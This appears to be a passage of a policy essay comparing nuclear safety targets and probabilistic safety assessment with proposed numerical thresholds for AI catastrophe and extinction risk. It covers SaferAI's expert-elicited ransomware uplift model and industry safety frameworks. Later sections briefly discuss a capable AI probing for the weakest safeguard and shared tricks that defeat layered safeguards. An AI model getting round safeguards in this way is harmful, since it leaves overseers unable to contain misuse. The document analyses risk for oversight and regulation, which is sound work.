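Measured per year, the airliner limit is only about three times stricter than INSAG's core damage target for future plants. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year could fail catastrophically with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, compared with INSAG's target of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The two published figures differ by a factor of 10,000 because one is per hour and the other is per year.

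The total risk also depends on the number of reactors. If 400 reactors each just meet the target of 10⁻⁴ a year, the expected total is 0.04 core damage accidents a year, or one every 25 years.

The choice of unit would matter even more for AI. If 20 developers each ran ten models, a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year for each model would allow one catastrophe every 50 years on average. The same limit for each developer would allow one every 500 years, and a single worldwide limit would allow one every 10,000 years. Applying the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ to each conversation would allow an average of one catastrophe a day if there were a billion conversations a day.

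A limit on extinction risk makes sense only if it is worldwide, because extinction can happen only once and it doesn't matter whose model causes it. Sharing Russell's 10⁻⁸ a year equally among the 200 hypothetical models would leave each with 5 × 10⁻¹¹. When a new developer arrived, somebody would have to decide whether to shrink everyone else's share or give the newcomer none. Nuclear regulators have never had to share out a global limit in this way.

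Some proposals limit the *added* risk of a model, so they need a baseline to compare it with. Raman and colleagues warn against using the models already on the market, because each release could then be slightly more dangerous than the last. If every new model may raise the total risk by 10%, the risk reaches almost seven times its original level after 20 releases. Raman and colleagues are especially concerned about models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them. A regulator can shut down a reactor that misses its target, which ends the risk of further accidents from running it, but the risk from a downloaded model continues as long as people keep copies.

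### How much rarer a worse disaster should be

Russell assumes that extinction should be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. That factor is surprisingly small, given that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths.

A common alternative is to make the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths, so that the expected number of deaths per year stays the same. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams include lines of this type. A stricter rule would reduce the frequency with the square of the number of deaths, on the view that one disaster with 1,000 victims is worse than 1,000 accidents with one victim each. Starting from an arbitrary limit of 10⁻⁵ a year for an accident that kills 100 people, the two rules give:

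| Deaths | Proportional | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 billion | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻²¹ |

The rules differ by a factor of about 100 million in how often they allow extinction. Even the proportional rule allows it only once in about eight trillion years, and nobody could demonstrate that a system meets that limit. A rule that works for dams is therefore useless for extinction, which is another reason to prefer Russell's comparison with asteroids.

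*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. An extinction risk at Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ a year adds 10⁻⁸ to everyone's individual risk. The American health objectives allow a nuclear plant to add 50 times more, 5 × 10⁻⁷, to its neighbours' risk of early death. If only individual risk counted, AI could have a yearly extinction risk of one in two million and still meet the American standard. The case for a stricter limit has to be that losing everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, for example because no later generations would be born.

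### Whether benefits should count

In a world of 8 billion people, Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ a year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. If advanced AI saved 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, refusing it to avoid those 80 deaths would look like a mistake. If we count only expected deaths among people now alive, the benefit would outweigh an extinction risk of up to about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ a year, 125 times Russell's limit. Russell accepts part of this argument for including benefits in the threshold. According to Koch, he said in Munich that people tolerate the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable.

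The calculation leaves out future generations, and it compares AI with no AI at all. The decision is more often whether to release a system now or make it safer first, so the relevant benefit is only what would be lost by waiting. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* adds that humanity faces no looming threat to its existence that only superintelligence could avert. Such a threat would make it easier to justify accepting a higher risk.

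Khlaaf and West, both at the AI Now Institute, object to who is weighing the risks against the benefits. They argue that AI companies count a lead over China as a benefit large enough to justify lower safety standards, especially in military systems. The engineer Chauncey Starr, whose work on acceptable risk preceded the nuclear safety goals, worked during a real nuclear arms race but did not treat a lead over a rival as a reason to lower safety standards. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and elected institutions should decide which ones to accept.

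Khlaaf and West agree with Russell that AI should meet the standards of older dangerous technologies, but they consider "existential" risk speculative and think attention to it helps companies avoid ordinary safety engineering. They want limits for particular systems in particular uses. This makes the unit problem easier for a targeting system, which has a definite job and a definite number of uses, but not for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list everything people will do with it.

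As a compromise, regulators could borrow from British nuclear regulation and set a fixed upper limit on risk that no benefit would justify exceeding. Below that limit, they could weigh benefits and costs, as British nuclear regulators do under the principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer could then argue that another safeguard isn't worth its cost, but not that competition with China justifies a higher limit.

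### What companies and governments have adopted

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Raman and colleagues found in February 2025 that capability thresholds dominated the companies' frameworks. They pointed out that a capability threshold still contains an implicit judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and West complain that the companies promise in their frameworks to prevent "catastrophe" without defining it or attaching a number.

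Regulators have also set no numerical threshold for likelihood in two prominent cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has companies define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and lets them add estimates of risk. California's frontier AI law of the same year defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For likelihood, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

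The survey respondents strongly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), but they didn't want governments to do it alone either (−0.42). However, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had largely defined the existing thresholds, and that new models were starting to approach them.

Russell wants developers to prove before release that they meet a numerical risk limit. In a January 2026 webinar, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he described the companies' reply as "We don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk". He answered that nobody would accept this from the makers of nuclear power stations, medicines or aeroplanes. But he thinks nobody understands large language models well enough to calculate their risks.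 If no developer can show that it meets the limit, the limit acts as a ban. Russell has signed a call for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

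## Whether the estimates behind a threshold can be trusted

In his comparison, Stuart Russell assumes that a nuclear operator, unlike an AI developer, can calculate its risk well enough to show that it meets a limit. The accident record is one way to check this. By 1988, when INSAG first published its targets, the world's power reactors had run for about 4,600 reactor-years, and two reactors, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had suffered severe core damage. That is a rate of 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, over four times INSAG's target for existing plants.

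Two accidents don't prove that reactors were missing the target. If every plant had exactly met the target of 10⁻⁴, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.46. The Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare independent events, then gives about an 8% chance of two or more.

The record is now much longer, with 20,551 reactor-years counted by the IAEA as of January 2026. A fleet that just met the target would have had about two accidents in that time. The actual number depends on how one counts. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan led to core damage in three reactors. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) also includes three smaller meltdowns at commercial plants, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany.

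| Accidents counted | Number | Per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 34% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6% |
| Fukushima as one, plus the smaller meltdowns | 6 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% |

Raju argues for counting Fukushima as three accidents, because all three reactors also contribute to the reactor-years. That is right for the average frequency but not for the last column, because the Poisson formula used there holds only for independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three.

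The result depends more on whether smaller meltdowns are counted, such as the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent, which melted 50 kg of fuel. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, leave such cases out, citing a common definition of core damage as the melting of at least 1% of the core. Under that definition, the record is compatible with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. If the smaller meltdowns are included, there are six accidents, and bad luck becomes a poor explanation for why the record exceeds that rate.

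### Old plants and improved ones

Published comparisons put the historical frequency at a few times 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues get 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ from five damaged reactors in 15,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. A statistical study summarised in *Nuclear security* (2016) estimates one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and finds little or no sign that the industry learned from past accidents. Raju counts eight damaged reactors by the end of 2012 and gets 5.2 × 10⁻⁴.

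Raju compares this with the frequencies manufacturers calculate for new designs: 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Areva's EPR, 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. He concludes that the record rules out such low frequencies with near certainty, and that this holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time. But his data come almost entirely from older designs, so he has to assume how much safer new ones are. His result is a good reason to distrust a figure of 10⁻⁷ for the fleet that has operated so far, but a weaker reason to reject it for a plant with new safety systems.

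Near misses provide more data than accidents. Wheatley and colleagues use precursors, events that would have damaged the core if something else had also failed. Analysts estimate the chance that each event would have led to core damage, add up these chances and divide the total by the number of reactor-years. For example, 100 events with a one in 1,000 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, give a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

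By this method, American plants have improved a great deal. The NRC put their core damage frequency at 2.3 × 10⁻³ for 1969–1979, more than twenty times INSAG's later target. Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the years since 1980, which meets the target, and they credit the changes that followed Three Mile Island. Their result contradicts the finding of little or no learning. It is probably the better guide to American plants because it rests on far more events.

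Estimates based on near misses do not test probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) independently, because the probability assigned to each near miss comes from a PSA model. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

The early estimates could be badly wrong. Raju recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that three major subsystems would each fail only once in 100 years. The NRC's figure for core damage in the following decade is 2,300 times higher. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because core damage need not be catastrophic, but General Electric's estimate also depended on the assumption that the three subsystems would fail independently.

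### What the Fukushima assessments left out

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. This was a common-cause failure, like the shared fault in the two-diesel example, but the cause came from outside the plant.

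Before 2011, Japan's mandatory rules did not fully include probabilistic assessment. According to Zheng and colleagues, plants relied on fixed design assumptions that left out severe but unlikely external hazards. The risk was conceivable at the time, since there were opportunities in 2008 to strengthen the Fukushima Daiichi plant against tsunamis, but the work was put off.

Wheatley and colleagues estimate a historical core damage frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Japan, South Korea and India together if the 2011 tsunami is left out. Including the tsunami adds 12.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 90% of the total. The tsunami figure includes four reactors at the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, where one of four external power lines survived and the staff prevented core damage.

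A full PSA for Fukushima would have had to consider tsunamis, which can be read as a case for doing more PSA, but it would also have needed an estimate of how often a tsunami of that height arrives. Proske's *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants* defends the method against its critics but still lists large uncertainties for earthquakes and floods. Zheng and colleagues report that Japanese utilities now calculate core damage frequencies of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰ a year from particular external events. The lower figure means once in ten billion years, over twice the age of the Earth, so no geological record can confirm it.

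### Why operating experience cannot settle it

Suppose that regulators wanted to confirm a frequency of 10⁻⁴ from experience alone, with 95% confidence. If the true frequency is λ, the chance of no accident in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). To reject every frequency above 10⁻⁴, the regulators need enough accident-free years to bring that chance down to 5% at λ = 10⁻⁴:

T = 3.0 / 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 reactor-years

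The 415 reactors now in operation would take 72 years to accumulate 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Confirming INSAG's target of 10⁻⁵ for future plants would require 300,000 reactor-years, which would take ten reactors of a new design 30,000 years.

Even a good fleet could fail such a test. Reactors with a true accident frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would have a 26% chance of at least one accident in 30,000 reactor-years. Engineers would also have modified or replaced most of the plants before the test ended.

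The INSAG targets can be used only through probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which relies on component data and known physics, such as how fast a core heats up without cooling. PSA has a much weaker basis for estimating failures with a shared cause, human decisions and rare natural hazards, and past accidents have exposed these weaknesses.

### What AI has instead of component data

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI system this way. An AI system's behaviour can also change with fine-tuning or a new release, and the system may fail in ways that no one included in the event tree.

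The underlying reason, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, is that developers produce a model by optimising billions of numbers against data, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic. This also rules out practical elimination, the other nuclear approach, because a designer can't remove the mechanism of an accident without knowing what it is.

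Wisakanto and colleagues respond by asking for less precise estimates. Their assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, which can be as wide as an order of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

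Bands avoid overstating what assessors know, but they can be hard to compare with a threshold. If an assessor finds 50 separate routes to a catastrophe and puts each between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year, the total is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and nobody can tell whether the system meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year.

### SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack

SaferAI, the nonprofit where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has gone further towards producing actual numbers. It defines a risk model as a scenario, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, combined with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each step is. A capability test score is only an input to such a model.

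SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. It has put one of them fully through a panel of human experts: a ransomware attack on a small company by criminals in the middle of a five-level scale of skill. The model multiplies four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. SaferAI first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the values would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Each expert gave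 a best guess, a range and a level of confidence, discussed the answers with the others, and then estimated again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

To combine the answers, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each estimate and samples from all of them many times. An invented example shows how this affects the uncertainty. Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $200,000. The yearly damage is $40 million. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 17.5%, the damage rises to $105 million.

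Suppose each of the four quantities is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, at 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of nine, from about $12 million to $950 million. If the errors are all in the same direction, the factor is 81, and the range is $1.3 million to $8.5 billion.

SaferAI assumes that the factors in its estimate are independent. That is hard to defend for cybercrime, because a more profitable attack attracts more attackers, who make more attempts. SaferAI also assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves, although companies that lose money to attacks will spend more on stopping them. The first error makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, so the overall effect is unclear.

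In SaferAI's results, the median damage rose with AI capability, and the uncertainty grew substantially between the best AI of late 2025 and a hypothetical one that solves every task in both tests. Gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for criminals without AI, but the reverse was true for those using the AI of late 2025. This suggests that defenders should pay more attention to movement inside the network.

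SaferAI has not yet checked the estimates against real incidents, and its experts complained that some test tasks had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to assess. Breaking the risk into steps can also hide disagreement. SaferAI finds that experts reason more easily about narrow questions and agree on them more often. But experts who agree on every step may still disagree about the total damage because they disagree about how the steps fit together, and this may not show when the organisers choose the model that combines the steps. SaferAI would like to ask experts for the total as well and compare it with the model's total, which would be a useful check.

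### Adversaries, copies and missing pathways

Cybercrime is a favourable case because there are many past attacks to learn from. Other AI risks are harder to model. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, and a sufficiently capable AI might too, whereas a natural hazard such as a tsunami does not target a plant's weak points. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, warn that against such an opponent, covering 99% of possible attacks may stop only 1% of actual attacks. A nearly complete list of pathways, which would be useful for a reactor, could therefore be almost worthless for AI.

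Failures are also likely to be correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. The invented bioweapons example needed safeguards that stop all but one in 950 attempts. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% would meet that requirement, letting through one in 1,000. But if one attacker in 100 finds a trick that defeats all three, about one in 90 gets through. As with the diesels, the shared cause accounts for most of the failures, and developers have even less data on it.

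There is hardly any method for estimating the most extreme AI risks. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. That leaves a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding it, compared with at least 80% under Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Nuclear analysts have also differed by orders of magnitude about the same system, but they could find out why by comparing their fault trees, which isn't possible with gut feelings.

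Objections like these came up at a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the organisers' account, puts them under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants said that frontier AI is new, keeps changing, has little accident history and serves too many purposes for anyone to list its risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. It was, but engineers could already test pumps and valves. The better lesson from the early nuclear years is that people took a long time to trust the numbers. A few years after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the NRC said it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable.

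### Who benefits from a low number

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, accepts in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm. But it considers them hard to implement without historical data or well-understood ways of failing. It recommends capability thresholds as a compromise for now, and sees promise in risk thresholds if robust estimation methods appear. The technical objection is fair, but developers who never have to publish an estimate have little reason to improve the methods.

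Collman and colleagues make that accusation directly. They write in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early 2025 and found that none included a process for estimating the probability of harm. They believe that an honest estimate would discourage investors and invite regulation, and that companies therefore have a strong incentive not to produce one.

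The best example from Collman and colleagues concerns persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its policy's commitments, saying it was not yet understood well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer would have a good reason to leave out a risk if it had evidence that the risk was below some stated level, but a lack of understanding is not such evidence. They want developers to publish a number, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more.

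A compulsory number would not remove the incentive, and could bring on the "curse of 10⁻⁶" that Japanese specialists fear. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement that would help, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit. This depends on auditors who can identify what is missing from a model, and the field has not agreed on how they should do that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) looks for unsolved problems in the stages of risk management, including estimating likelihood and deciding which risks to accept.

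### What a rough estimate is good for

Nuclear engineers use PSA mainly to compare designs and find weak points, which Wheatley and colleagues consider more valuable than its estimate of the absolute level of risk. A comparison can be correct despite large errors if they affect both sides equally. For example, if SaferAI's experts overrate every attack step by the same factor, the order of the bottlenecks doesn't change.

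Writing the numbers down also exposes the assumptions behind them. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study could challenge specific data and modelling choices, which they could not have done with a general assurance that the plants were safe. Although its estimate of total risk was unreliable, the study was right that small, ordinary-looking faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had preoccupied regulators. The Three Mile Island accident, four years later, began with faults of that kind.

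A rough estimate can also show that a risk is far above a limit. In the invented ransomware example, the estimated damage is $105 million. If the errors were independent, the range would be $12 million to $950 million, all of it above a limit of $10 million a year. If the errors were shared, the range would start at $1.3 million, and the estimate could not show whether the damage exceeded the limit.

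The gap is much wider for extinction. Even if an estimate of a 10% risk this century were 1,000 times too high, the true risk would still be far above Russell's looser limit of 10⁻⁸ a year. Someone who regards the 10% as a wild guess can reasonably doubt that it is accurate even to within a factor of 1,000. But with the same margin of error, a developer would need an estimate below 10⁻¹¹ a year to show that it met the limit, and no existing method could support one.
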